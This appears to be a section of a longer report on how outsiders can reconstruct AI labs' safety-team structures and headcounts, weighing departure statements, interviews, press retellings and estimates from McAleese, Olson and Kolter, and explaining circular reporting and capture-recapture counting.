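Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, gave a long interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, released on 2 June 2026. Listeners had most often asked whether his team had a hard veto over any part of training or releasing a future AGI. Shah disliked the question because he thought it cast the team and the company as adversaries, but he answered that the team's role is advisory and that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule its recommendations.

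Shah also said he would raise a warning with his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agreed, she would take it up another level and recommend against the launch.

Shah's answer settles a question the team's July 2026 job ad left open, at least as of the interview. It also helps explain why the team's list of leaders shrank between February 2025, when it included Dragan, and July 2026, when it didn't. According to Shah, Dragan had started as head of safety, now co-led post-training for Google's Gemini models, and was still his manager. Anyone who dropped her from the chart because the 2026 post doesn't mention her may have removed a link between Shah and the top of the company.

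Shah treats her position as a strength because it gives her a lot of influence. People who favour the separation in the EU's Code of Practice might worry that the first person to hear a safety objection also helps run work that the objection could delay. Shah's answer describes a procedure, and only an actual case would show how well it works.

Shah wasn't equally well placed to know everything he said.

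| What Shah said | How he would know |
|---|---|
| His team advises and can't overrule Pichai | First-hand |
| Dragan is his manager and passes on warnings she agrees with | First-hand |
| His team had a couple of vacancies | First-hand |
| The security team was hiring engineers to work on AI control | Second-hand but close, since they would work with his team |
| Google tests for present-day harms before any launch | Probably second-hand, since his team works mainly on future risks |
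| Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic and OpenAI | First-hand for his own team, second-hand for the rivals |

The row about present-day harms is easy to misread. Shah said that if the results of those tests are bad enough, "we won't launch that model". Given his earlier answer, he must have meant Google, but a reader could take "we" to mean his team and conclude that it can stop a release.

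Engineers hired for the security vacancy would do safety work without belonging to the AGI safety team, which affects headcounts. Shah also expected to make fewer open calls for applicants because AI-assisted applications had made screening so tedious. Someone tracking job ads could easily mistake that for a hiring slowdown.

### What "right now" meant

The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded the conversation on 4 December 2025, 180 days before it came out. He gives that date in the summary he posted with the episode, but he also writes that Google DeepMind is hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI "right now". A job seeker who read the summary in June could reasonably have looked elsewhere, but the team announced a hiring round in July.

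The comparison may still have been true in July, since a lab can open a hiring round yet recruit less than its rivals. But the interview is evidence only for December. Shah himself warned that one of the vacancies he mentioned would probably be gone by the time anyone heard about it.

Wiblin updated one passage, in which Shah discussed the language of commitment in Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic later published a new version that mostly dropped the word "commitment", so Wiblin inserted a note explaining the order of events. The passage on hiring has no such note. An interview's claims should therefore be dated to the day of the recording, even when most of its audience hears them much later.

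Setting the date aside, the hiring claim is fairly believable. Shah was talking to an audience full of possible applicants, and a manager who wants to recruit them gains nothing by admitting that rivals offer more jobs. But he gave no figures, so the claim can't support an estimate of how fast any of the three labs was growing.

### A researcher without a team to run

Filan interviewed Samuel Albanie, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, in episode 45 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, released in July 2025. They discussed the lab's long paper on its approach to AGI safety, the roadmap that Shah had listed among his goals for the year. This interview was also recorded earlier than its release date suggests. Filan mentions that the paper has just come out, and Albanie refers to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, as an article from the last few days. *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025,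 so they must have spoken early that month.

Albanie had worked mostly on the paper's section about assumptions, and could explain which ones he found hardest to defend and how writing them down had changed his research plans. But he had no good answer when Filan asked when the lab had first planned the document. He also doubted that the plan was tied to 2030, then withdrew the objection after Filan read him a passage about a five-year horizon. Nobody remembers every line of a long paper with many authors, so when an author's memory and the text differ on what the paper says, outsiders should rely on the text.

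Albanie revealed little about structure. When Filan asked why the lab still worked on interpretability, Albanie said that people on his team have different tastes in research, and that the team's direction comes partly from them and partly from above. Shah had written in February 2025 that researchers mostly choose their own projects. Albanie's account is compatible with Shah's but gives managers a bit more say. Albanie may be the better witness on this point, because managers can believe they give people more freedom than those people feel they have. The two accounts aren't fully independent, since both men work for the same lab and made their statements publicly.

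Albanie also said that people were "thinking a lot about" the danger of AI systems asking each other for harmful information. He didn't say who those people were, and they could be a few colleagues who discuss it informally, so it would be a mistake to add a team for this to the map.

### What people put in their farewells

Departure statements mix facts about a team with judgements about the company, often in the same sentence. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, gave his reasons for leaving in posts on X in May 2024. Brundage set his out at length that October in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. Sharma's *Why I Left Anthropic* reproduces the letter he sent to colleagues in February 2026. Two more people spoke out in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October,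 according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

| Speaker | Facts about structure | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | His role; his team was sometimes short of computing power | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Brundage | His three successive roles; whom he advised; where each part of his team would go | No frontier lab is ready for AGI; publishing limits had become too tight for him |
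| Sharma | His last day | People at Anthropic face constant pressure to set aside what matters most |
| Coxon | His employer | The labs will soon have superhuman systems |
| Robinson | His role | OpenAI's culture is "broken" |

Brundage's statement is the mildest of these and the most useful for reconstructing OpenAI's teams. He wrote that the Economic Research team, until recently a subteam of his AGI Readiness team under Pamela Mishkin, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Other teams would absorb the rest of AGI Readiness, and he was handing some projects to a Mission Alignment team that Josh Achiam was building. An outsider could update part of OpenAI's organization chart from this, but would need to check it a few months later because Brundage was describing a plan. In 2026, Rosie Campbell testified that managers had told her AGI Readiness would close, which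 supports his account of its breakup.

Most people who quoted Brundage chose his line that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", which sounds like an accusation on its own. He went on to write that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being ready today is different from being on track to be ready in time.

Readers may also look for hidden complaints in polite statements. Brundage wrote that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about OpenAI's gaps. A suspicious reader could infer that they hadn't listened, but he could have written the same thing if he was satisfied with their response. He did have reasons to be tactful. He still hoped to publish a paper with OpenAI, and he had told colleagues that the company had offered to support his next work. OpenAI publicly supported his decision to leave.

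### Was Leike's team short of computing power?

Leike's first public statement was just "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). Three days later he posted the thread that made news. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that over the past few months his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

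Sam Altman conceded Leike's general point in a post quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024), writing that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) recorded that the next day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that delaying releases to meet their safety bar would be fine. These statements responded to Leike's judgement about priorities but did not test his factual claim about computing power.

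A journalist tested Leike's departure statement within days. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the work of Superalignment, the team Leike had led with Ilya Sutskever. When OpenAI launched the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to that. The team could ask for extra capacity between quarterly budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

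The refusals directly support Leike's claim. It is harder to say whether OpenAI also broke its promise, because one source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. If it meant 20% in each year, the team should have had most of a year's share by May 2024. If OpenAI could spread the total evenly over four years, at 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% after ten months. OpenAI could even have planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year. So even if the sources are right that the team was nowhere near 20%, that doesn't show that OpenAI had missed a deadline.

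Kahn's sources were anonymous, and readers can't tell how many had worked on the team and shared its frustrations. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and staff pressure brought him back. One source insisted that the team had been short from the start. That disagreement makes the basic claim somewhat more credible, because sources who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on the timing too.

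Sutskever, Leike's co-lead, left in the same week but was much more optimistic. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and praised its leaders by name. This doesn't conflict with what Leike wrote about the team's resources, because Sutskever was making a prediction about the company. Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever had no access to the team's work after November 2023 and played no part in directing it, despite reports that he was still doing so remotely. If they were right, he was in no position to know how much computing power the team got in early 2024.

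John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left for Anthropic that August, is a better witness on the other side. He wrote that he wasn't leaving because of any lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He was joining a competitor, so he had little obvious reason to flatter them. He may have had a different sort of support in mind than Leike did, or things may have improved after Leike left. Either way, his account is a reason not to assume that everyone who worked on alignment at OpenAI shared Leike's view.

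### How one sentence changed in the press

Mrinank Sharma led a research team in Anthropic's safeguards work. In his departure letter, quoted by The Decoder, he writes that he has repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and in society at large.

Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that, according to Sharma, "the safety team" constantly faced those pressures, but his remark was about the whole organisation. Someone mapping Anthropic could read Semafor's version as evidence that managers were pressuring safety staff in particular, which the original sentence doesn't establish. Semafor also linked the pressures to his concerns about bioterrorism and other risks. In the letter, as quoted in Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'*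 (2026), Sharma mentioned bioweapons in a different passage, about the many crises facing the world.

NDTV's headline also overstated Sharma's job. *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits* implies that he led AI safety for the whole company, but the article describes him as the leader of the safeguards research team. A reader who saw only the headline might add a post he never held to a chart of Anthropic's safety teams, and then record it as vacant.

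It would be hard to clear this up by asking Sharma, because he announced that he was entering a period of silence to rest and reflect. He wrote that he had intended this all along. Silence of this kind isn't evidence that a company has gagged anyone.

Coxon's warning reached far more people than Sharma's, with Fortune (2026) reporting an audience of over 100 million overnight. Fortune also reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Their agreement deserves more weight than the size of the audience, because they still had jobs to lose. But the passage Fortune quotes is about the technology, which Coxon expects will soon be able to "hack anything". Colleagues who share that fear support his forecast, but an outsider learns almost nothing from their agreement about how Anthropic organises its safety work.

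Robinson, who complained of a "broken" culture at OpenAI, had a job that should have given him a wide view of how the company tests its models. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Both statements could be true, since a company can add controls even while one of its managers considers its culture beyond repair.

### Who speaks, and who stays quiet

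Most people who leave a lab never publish a reason, and those who do are more likely to have a grievance, which can badly skew what outsiders conclude. Fortune (2024) lists eight other people who left OpenAI in 2024 after working on safety, including Schulman, most of them far less well known than Leike.

The invented lab from the first section has 137 safety staff and loses about 27 of them, a fifth, each year. Suppose five leave because they disagree with the lab about safety and 22 leave for other reasons, such as a better offer or a move to another city. If 40% of the first group and 5% of the second publish a statement, the public will see about three statements a year, two of them critical. It would look as if two-thirds of leavers disagreed with the lab about safety, when fewer than a fifth did.

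People who stay have the opposite bias. They want their projects approved and their vacancies filled, and many own shares. Those who think worst of the company are also probably more likely to have resigned. Shah was trying to attract recruits when he called company safety teams probably the biggest technical force for making AI safe. When Brundage explained why he was leaving OpenAI, he said he had tried to be impartial about the company while working there but was sure he had been somewhat biased anyway.

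Until May 2024, OpenAI also gave leavers a strong financial reason to keep quiet. According to Kahn, the company required them to sign a separation agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising it. If they broke the clause or admitted it existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused, and said the shares had made up most of his family's wealth.

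When the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested shares, and released them from the promise except where the agreement bound both sides.

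Anthropic had used a milder version. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company's standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, but that vested shares were never at stake. He wrote that the company was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the terms. Former employees disputed this, saying the secrecy requirement had been explicit.

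These changes make it hard to compare periods. If people leaving OpenAI criticised it more often after May 2024, the company may have become worse, or they may just have risked less by speaking out. For the same reason, a warm farewell from before the change is weaker evidence than one from after it. Sutskever's came a few days before the terms changed, and Schulman's more than two months after.

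Even when a lab drops a ban on criticism, former staff normally still owe it confidentiality, which can cover headcounts, budgets and internal decisions. A former employee therefore takes much less legal risk by posting that the culture is broken than by posting how many people work on her old team. This may be one reason why so many departure statements give opinions about a lab but few details of how it is organised.

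Labs also dismiss people over confidentiality. Hetzner lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, among the 2024 departures. OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He also linked the dismissal to a memo about weak security that he had sent to board members. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised hadn't led to his departure. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without the document and the company's rules. But colleagues who heard about the case would have good reason to say less, even about harmless details such as who works with whom.

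Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, developers must not stop staff who manage the most serious risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. Staff don't get the same protection for talking to a reporter or writing a blog post. The most detailed accounts may therefore go to officials and never become public.

### Testing a single claim

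Testing each claim separately works better than deciding whether a person is trustworthy. Shah, for example, knew his own manager's name but could only guess at OpenAI's hiring.

The first test is whether the speaker was in a position to know. A job title isn't enough, as Sutskever's case shows, so it helps to ask which meetings, budgets or messages the speaker would have seen. The second test is what period the claim describes. Leike resigned in May 2024, but his complaint about computing power covered the preceding months.

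A claim is specific if somebody could show it to be wrong. "We struggled for computing power" is specific, because budgets and refused requests would show whether it was true. "We face pressures" is hardly specific, since it could describe almost any workplace.

Judging whether a claim goes against the speaker's interest takes care, because people's interests change when they leave. Leike risked his OpenAI shares by criticising the company, whether or not he had signed the agreement. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for researchers, so his criticism also suited his next employer. Brundage was moving into policy advocacy, where a reputation for independence is useful.

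The last test is whether an independent source supports the claim. Ten articles that quote the same letter provide no more support than the letter itself. Support from former teammates is weaker evidence than support from someone in another department or a document written at the time.

| Claim | Placed to know? | Period | Specific? | Against interest? | Independent support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
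| Shah: his team has no veto | Yes | December 2025 | Yes | Somewhat, since applicants might prefer a veto | Little; the job ad comes from his own team |
| Leike: his team was short of computing power | Yes | Early 2024 | Mostly, though without amounts | Yes, at the time | Some, from Kahn's sources |
| Sutskever: OpenAI will build safe AGI | Not on the team's recent work | The future | No | No | Nobody can confirm a forecast yet |
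| Brundage: other teams will absorb his | Yes | Late 2024 | Yes | No | Yes, from Campbell's testimony |
| Sharma: people at Anthropic face pressures | Yes | Up to February 2026 | No | Somewhat | Too vague to check |

A claim can fail one of these tests and still belong on the map. Brundage lost nothing by explaining where his colleagues would go, but his account is still the best of the five on structure. Failing the first test is more serious, because even a specific claim made against the speaker's interest is weak evidence if the speaker was guessing. Claims that pass should go on the map with the speaker and date, as in "no veto, according to the team's leader, December 2025".

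## How many people work on safety at each lab?

People who leave a lab seldom say how many colleagues they had, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey prints no headcount for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Published estimates for OpenAI alone differ more than tenfold. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, put its AGI safety staff at about 16 in August 2024. A 2025 dataset lists 15, and Zico Kolter gave a figure of about 200 in court testimony in spring 2026.

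OpenAI grew quickly over those two years, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference. The three figures cover different groups of people, and only the dataset came with even a rough rule for who to include.

### A dataset built from team pages

The dataset comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates the size of the whole field, including universities, nonprofits and government institutes as well as companies. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, publications and associated people, then made "an intuitive guess based on this information". His totals were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

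| Lab | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | No entry |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |

By this count, the three labs together employed 85 technical safety staff, about 14% of the field. The UK government's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any one of the labs. The count has no governance entry for Anthropic, but this is a gap in the data, since the company has policy staff.

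Readers who commented on the post thought the lab figures were low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had 40 or more people. That is plausible, because a year earlier a member of the team had said any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, and the team's published growth percentages fit a size of 44. McAleese's estimate of 30 is at the bottom of that year-old range. Another reader was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had so few safety staff and asked whom McAleese had counted. He replied that he included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and had judged their size partly from research agendas and papers. He conceded that he might have underestimated two fast-growing companies, and added that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which his method would miss.

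In February 2025, Rohin Shah said that Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team than Google DeepMind. McAleese's figures make it only a third larger, which is another reason to doubt them. If Google DeepMind had 40 people and Shah was right, Anthropic must have had well over 40.

A third commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had only gone up. His 2022 estimate for 2016 was under 50 technical people, but the new dataset has over 100 for that year. The commenter suggested that each update adds people who had already been working on safety, so the current total of 600 technical staff might need to rise by 50% to 100%, which would make it roughly 900 to 1,200.

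McAleese's reply weakens this argument. He had added more organisations, which does suggest that the current list has gaps too. But he had also changed how he estimated past numbers. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size, while the new one assumed that it had always been its current size. The change has a large effect on Google DeepMind, which he dates to 2010. For a lab of that age with 30 safety staff in 2025, it raises the 2016 estimate from about 13 to 30, without anyone having found more staff. The upward revisions are therefore weaker evidence about present numbers than they seem, and hardly any evidence about a single lab's entry, which doesn't change when McAleese adds other organisations.

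Anyone reusing the dataset should also add up the rows. A reader spotted that the nonprofit Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people and with 40. McAleese agreed this was a mistake, and the table now has one entry of 30. The rows add up to 629 (including 25 people at organisations that have since closed), but the total printed underneath is still 645.

### Olson's 373

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, Parmy Olson compared the number of safety staff at AI labs with their whole workforce. The opening paragraphs, which are free to read, offer her "rough estimate" but no total. The total appears in summaries such as *Safety's rounding error*, from the news digest Mentat. According to Mentat, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. Mentat also warns that she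 didn't disclose her counting method or define a safety role. Anyone using the number should first check the full column for a method and, if there isn't one, record the number only as a columnist's estimate.

Olson's total of 373 also looks more exact than it can be. Mentat gives roughly 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If Olson added those to her figures for the other two labs, the last digit of her total is meaningless, because OpenAI's figure is approximate. Subtracting them leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, compared with McAleese's 70. The more likely explanation is that Olson included some staff McAleese left out, such as safeguards engineers, though both labs may have hired many people between the two estimates.

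Kolter's testimony also has 200 for OpenAI, which looks like confirmation. It may not be, because both figures could have come from the company.

A second weakness of percentages is that they also depend on when the total workforce was counted. Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. If OpenAI did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. Keeping the share at 4.4% would take about 356 safety staff.

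Sources also disagree about how many people Anthropic employs. A blog post, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), quotes that figure from a column Olson wrote in early February. Seven weeks later, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) put the total at about 1,500. A safety team of 100 would be 5% of the first total and almost 7% of the second.

Olson wrote in her March column that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit" on one transatlantic flight. Intelligibberish's retelling says that they would fit "easily" and that they include everyone "in the AI industry" whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm. If Mentat is right, though, Olson's count covered only four companies. McAleese's count for the wider field, including policy and advocacy, is about 1,100 people, which is more than any airliner can carry.

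### The counts side by side

The EA Crux Project, apparently an earlier version of Longterm Wiki, also estimates the number of safety staff at 30 to 50 for OpenAI, "50-100+" for Anthropic and "100+" for Google DeepMind. It gives their share of each company too, which helps to date the estimates. OpenAI's share is about 5% to 10%, which implies a company of at most 1,000 people. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023 and, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, 1,700 by October 2024, so the estimate seems to describe 2023 or the first part of 2024. For Anthropic, 50 to 100 people at about 20% implies a company of 250 to 500, at most a quarter of its size in February 2026, unless "100+" means closer to 400.

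| Source | As of | Method | Who counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, through Goldman | August 2024 | Former employee's estimate | Staff working on AGI safety | About 16 | | |
| A Google DeepMind team member | August 2024 | Insider's range | The AGI safety team, loosely defined | | | 30–50 |
| EA Crux Project | Probably 2023–24 for OpenAI | Estimate | "Safety staff" | 30–50 | 50–100+ | 100+ |
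| McAleese | 2025 | Team pages, LinkedIn, publications and a guess | Full-time technical safety staff | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Olson, through Mentat | March 2026 | Undisclosed | Full-time safety staff, undefined | About 200 (Mentat's figure) | | |
| Kolter | Spring 2026 | Sworn testimony | People who work on safety, undefined | About 200 | | |

The figures in the OpenAI column rise more than tenfold in a year, but mostly because of a change in who is counted, so the column is not a reliable history of the team's size. Comparing labs within a row is safer, because one person at least tried to count them all the same way, though the order can still differ between rows. McAleese puts Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind, while the EA Crux Project seems to put Google DeepMind ahead, perhaps because it counted staff outside the AGI safety team.

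### One estimate and its retellings

Kokotajlo's figure was widely repeated. He told Goldman, then a reporter at Fortune, that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. Goldman accurately described this as a loss of "nearly half" (14 out of 30, or 47%).

Kokotajlo was in a good position to know the first number, 30, because he worked at OpenAI until April 2024. The second, 16, describes the company four months after he left, and he probably got some of it from friends who still worked there. It's also unclear whether the 16 were those left from the original 30 or the whole group at the time, including new hires. Readers can check part of the claim, though, because Goldman's article names ten people who left. Kokotajlo makes eleven, so if all eleven were among his 30, at most a few of the 14 departures lack a name. The Decoder had separately reported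 earlier in the year that OpenAI's safety teams had lost at least seven researchers.

Later articles changed the fraction to "more than half". Obsolete wrote in October 2024 that Fortune had reported the loss of "more than half" of the employees focused on AGI safety, and Windows Central also used the phrase. Kokotajlo's numbers were vague enough to allow this. If "about 30" meant 32 and "about 16" meant 15, 53% had left, but if they meant 28 and 17, only 39% had. Still, neither he nor Goldman claimed that a majority had left, and a reader of the later articles would think someone had counted the departures and found a majority.

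They also changed which group the loss applied to. Kokotajlo was talking about people who worked on AGI safety, and Goldman's article notes that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* applied the loss to the company's "safety team", while Windows Central applied it to the Superalignment team alone. If OpenAI had 100 safety staff of all kinds, losing 14 of them would be a loss of 14% rather than half.

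Fortune itself loosened the claim two months after publishing the original interview. In an October article about Brundage's departure, Fortune (2024) wrote that "it had become clear" by August that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone. The sentence presents Kokotajlo's estimate as established fact without mentioning him, and applies it to a broader group than he did.

Finally, *AI Safety Experts Flee OpenAI*, which AI in Arabia updated in April 2026, presents an old estimate as news. It opens by reporting that OpenAI "has lost" approximately half of its AGI safety researchers, but that estimate was 20 months old by the time of the update. A reader who took it as current and looked up the original numbers would conclude that OpenAI had 16 such researchers in 2026.

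In circular reporting, several publications repeat one source and so appear to confirm it. For example, someone searching in 2026 for how many safety staff OpenAI had lost would find at least half a dozen articles whose estimates all go back to Kokotajlo, but small differences between the articles would make them look like separate investigations. A wiki might also take a headcount from a news story, and another reporter might then take it from the wiki. If an editor adds the new story to the wiki as a second source, the wiki is indirectly citing itself but appears to have two independent estimates.

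Repetition of a headcount shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in it. Suppose a reader thinks a figure is twice as likely to be right as wrong, a probability of 67%. A second insider, who made his own count, would agree with the figure 80% of the time if it were right and 20% if it were wrong. His agreement is four times as likely if the figure is right, so it raises the odds from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the reader instead saw ten articles by journalists who had copied the figure, the odds would stay at 2 to 1, because the journalists would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong.

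Outsiders can test for circular reporting by tracing each article's attribution back to a person who could have counted the staff. When articles don't cite anyone, shared wording suggests copying, and shared mistakes are stronger evidence of it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, according to both Goldman and The Decoder. TechTwisted's *OpenAI's AI Safety Exodus* gives the date as April 2023, and Windows Central says he was there only "until early 2023". Two writers who had each checked the date would probably not get the same wrong year, so one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third article. TechTwisted still gives the 30 and the 16 correctly, which shows that a retelling can get the headcounts right and other facts wrong.

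### Estimating the people on no list

An outsider who has compiled one list of names from papers and another from profiles can use the overlap between them to make their own rough estimate of how many people are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

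Suppose an outsider finds 24 members of a lab's safety team through papers and 30 through profiles, and 15 people are on both lists. She has found 39 different people (24 + 30 − 15). Half of the people with profiles, 15 out of 30, also appear on papers. If papers pick up half of the whole team in the same way, the 24 authors are half of it, and the team has 48 members. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

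24 × 30 ÷ 15 = 48

The formula tends to run slightly high when the lists are short, and it breaks down if nobody is on both, because it would then divide by zero. The Chapman version corrects for this by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

(25 × 31 ÷ 16) − 1 ≈ 47

About eight or nine people are probably missing from both lists, but this estimate is very uncertain. One match fewer would raise the Lincoln-Petersen estimate to 51, and one more would lower it to 45. The standard formula for the Chapman version's sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 38 to 57, but the lower limit should be 39 because the outsider has already found that many people.

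That range covers only bad luck in who turned up on the lists. It takes for granted that the team stayed the same while she compiled them, that everyone on them belongs to the team, and that she matched the names correctly. Small failures have large effects:

| What went wrong | Correct calculation | The estimate of 48 was |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the 24 authors had left before she searched the profiles, and matched nobody | 21 × 30 ÷ 15 = 42 | Too high |
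| Six of the authors were outside trainees without a matching profile | 18 × 30 ÷ 15 = 36 | Too high |
| She missed three matches because people used different names | 24 × 30 ÷ 18 = 40 | Too high |
| Three of her matches were different people with the same name | 24 × 30 ÷ 12 = 60 | Too low |

Trainees are the most likely problem at a lab that mentors many outside researchers. Removing doubtful names before calculating helps, even if it shortens the lists.

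The method also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that people who appear on papers are as likely as their colleagues to have a profile. This is probably false for safety teams, because researchers have reasons to publish and to keep a profile, while people who work on misuse or security often do neither.

Suppose the team has 60 members. Forty are researchers, of whom 24 appear on papers and 25 have profiles. If publishing and having a profile are unrelated among researchers, 15 of them will be on both lists (24 × 25 ÷ 40). The other 20 members are safeguards engineers, who never publish, and five of them have profiles. The outsider again finds 24 authors, 30 profiles and 15 matches, and again estimates 48 members, which is 12 too few.

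The estimate is too low because the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes them look more complete than they are. Of the 60 staff, 24 appear on papers, or 40%. If all staff were equally likely to appear, 40% of the 30 people with profiles, or 12, would also be on papers. She found 15, because most of the people with profiles were researchers, who are more likely to appear on papers.

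Splitting the lists by type of work would have helped. For the researchers alone, 24 × 25 ÷ 15 gives the correct answer, 40. For the engineers she has five profiles and no papers, so the method can't produce an estimate, but she would at least know which part of the team she couldn't count. A different second list, such as speakers at security conferences, might include them. The estimate could also be too high if people without papers kept detailed profiles to make up for it, because the overlap would then be too small.

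### One lab under three rules

A compiler with several estimates and no full roster still has to decide what to write down. OpenAI is a good test because its published figures differ so much. Here are three boundary rules, from narrow to broad:

| Rule | Who counts | Published figure | Reasonable range | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Full-time technical safety researchers | 15 (McAleese) | 15–25 | 2025 |
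| Middle | The same people plus governance researchers | 25 (McAleese's two entries) | 25–35 | 2025 |
| Broad | Everyone who works on safety, including model policy and investigations | About 200 (Kolter) | 150–250 | Spring 2026 |

The upper end of the narrow range adjusts McAleese's estimate of 15 people at OpenAI using Google DeepMind, the only lab where an insider's range is available to check his method. He estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind, and the insider's range went up to 50. If his OpenAI estimate was too low by the same proportion, it should be 25. Even that may be low, because in 2026 OpenAI was advertising jobs on alignment oversight, misalignment and agent safety, and 25 people would be few for all of that work. The middle range adds his estimate of ten governance staff, which is also a guess. The broad range allows for the possibility that Kolter was rounding to the nearest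 hundred.

Many readers would find it most natural to count all technical staff on safety teams, including the people who build safeguards but excluding policy and investigations staff. No published count uses that definition. The number is presumably between 15 and 200, but a compiler should leave the entry blank rather than use the midpoint, which would be an invented number that others might quote.

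OpenAI has also changed what a future count would measure. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president role, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Even if everyone kept the same job, a count of the safety department's staff might now come to zero, or it might include hundreds of researchers who have never worked on safety. A rule based on the work people do, such as "spends at least half their time on safety", would still work after the merger, but outsiders would find it much harder to apply.

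A headcount should come with a range, a rule for who counts, a date and the name of whoever made the estimate. A better entry than "OpenAI has 200 safety staff" would be "150 to 250 people, counting everyone who works on safety, including model policy and investigations; spring 2026, before the July merger; based on a round figure a board member gave under oath". The longer entry lets a reader who later finds McAleese's figure of 15 see why the two numbers differ.

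## Where have public pictures been wrong, disputed or out of date?

OpenAI's July 2026 merger immediately made many accurate descriptions of the company's structure out of date. Other descriptions were wrong from the start because someone mistook a plan for a working team or confused two teams with similar names. Outsiders have made nearly every kind of mistake about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. Its leadership changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2026, and in August 2026 the company and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the team still existed.

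### Preparedness from 2023 to early 2026

In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced the team with the words "we are building". Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would lead it. The team would test models for four dangers: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. It would also write the company's policy on these risks, which became the Preparedness Framework.

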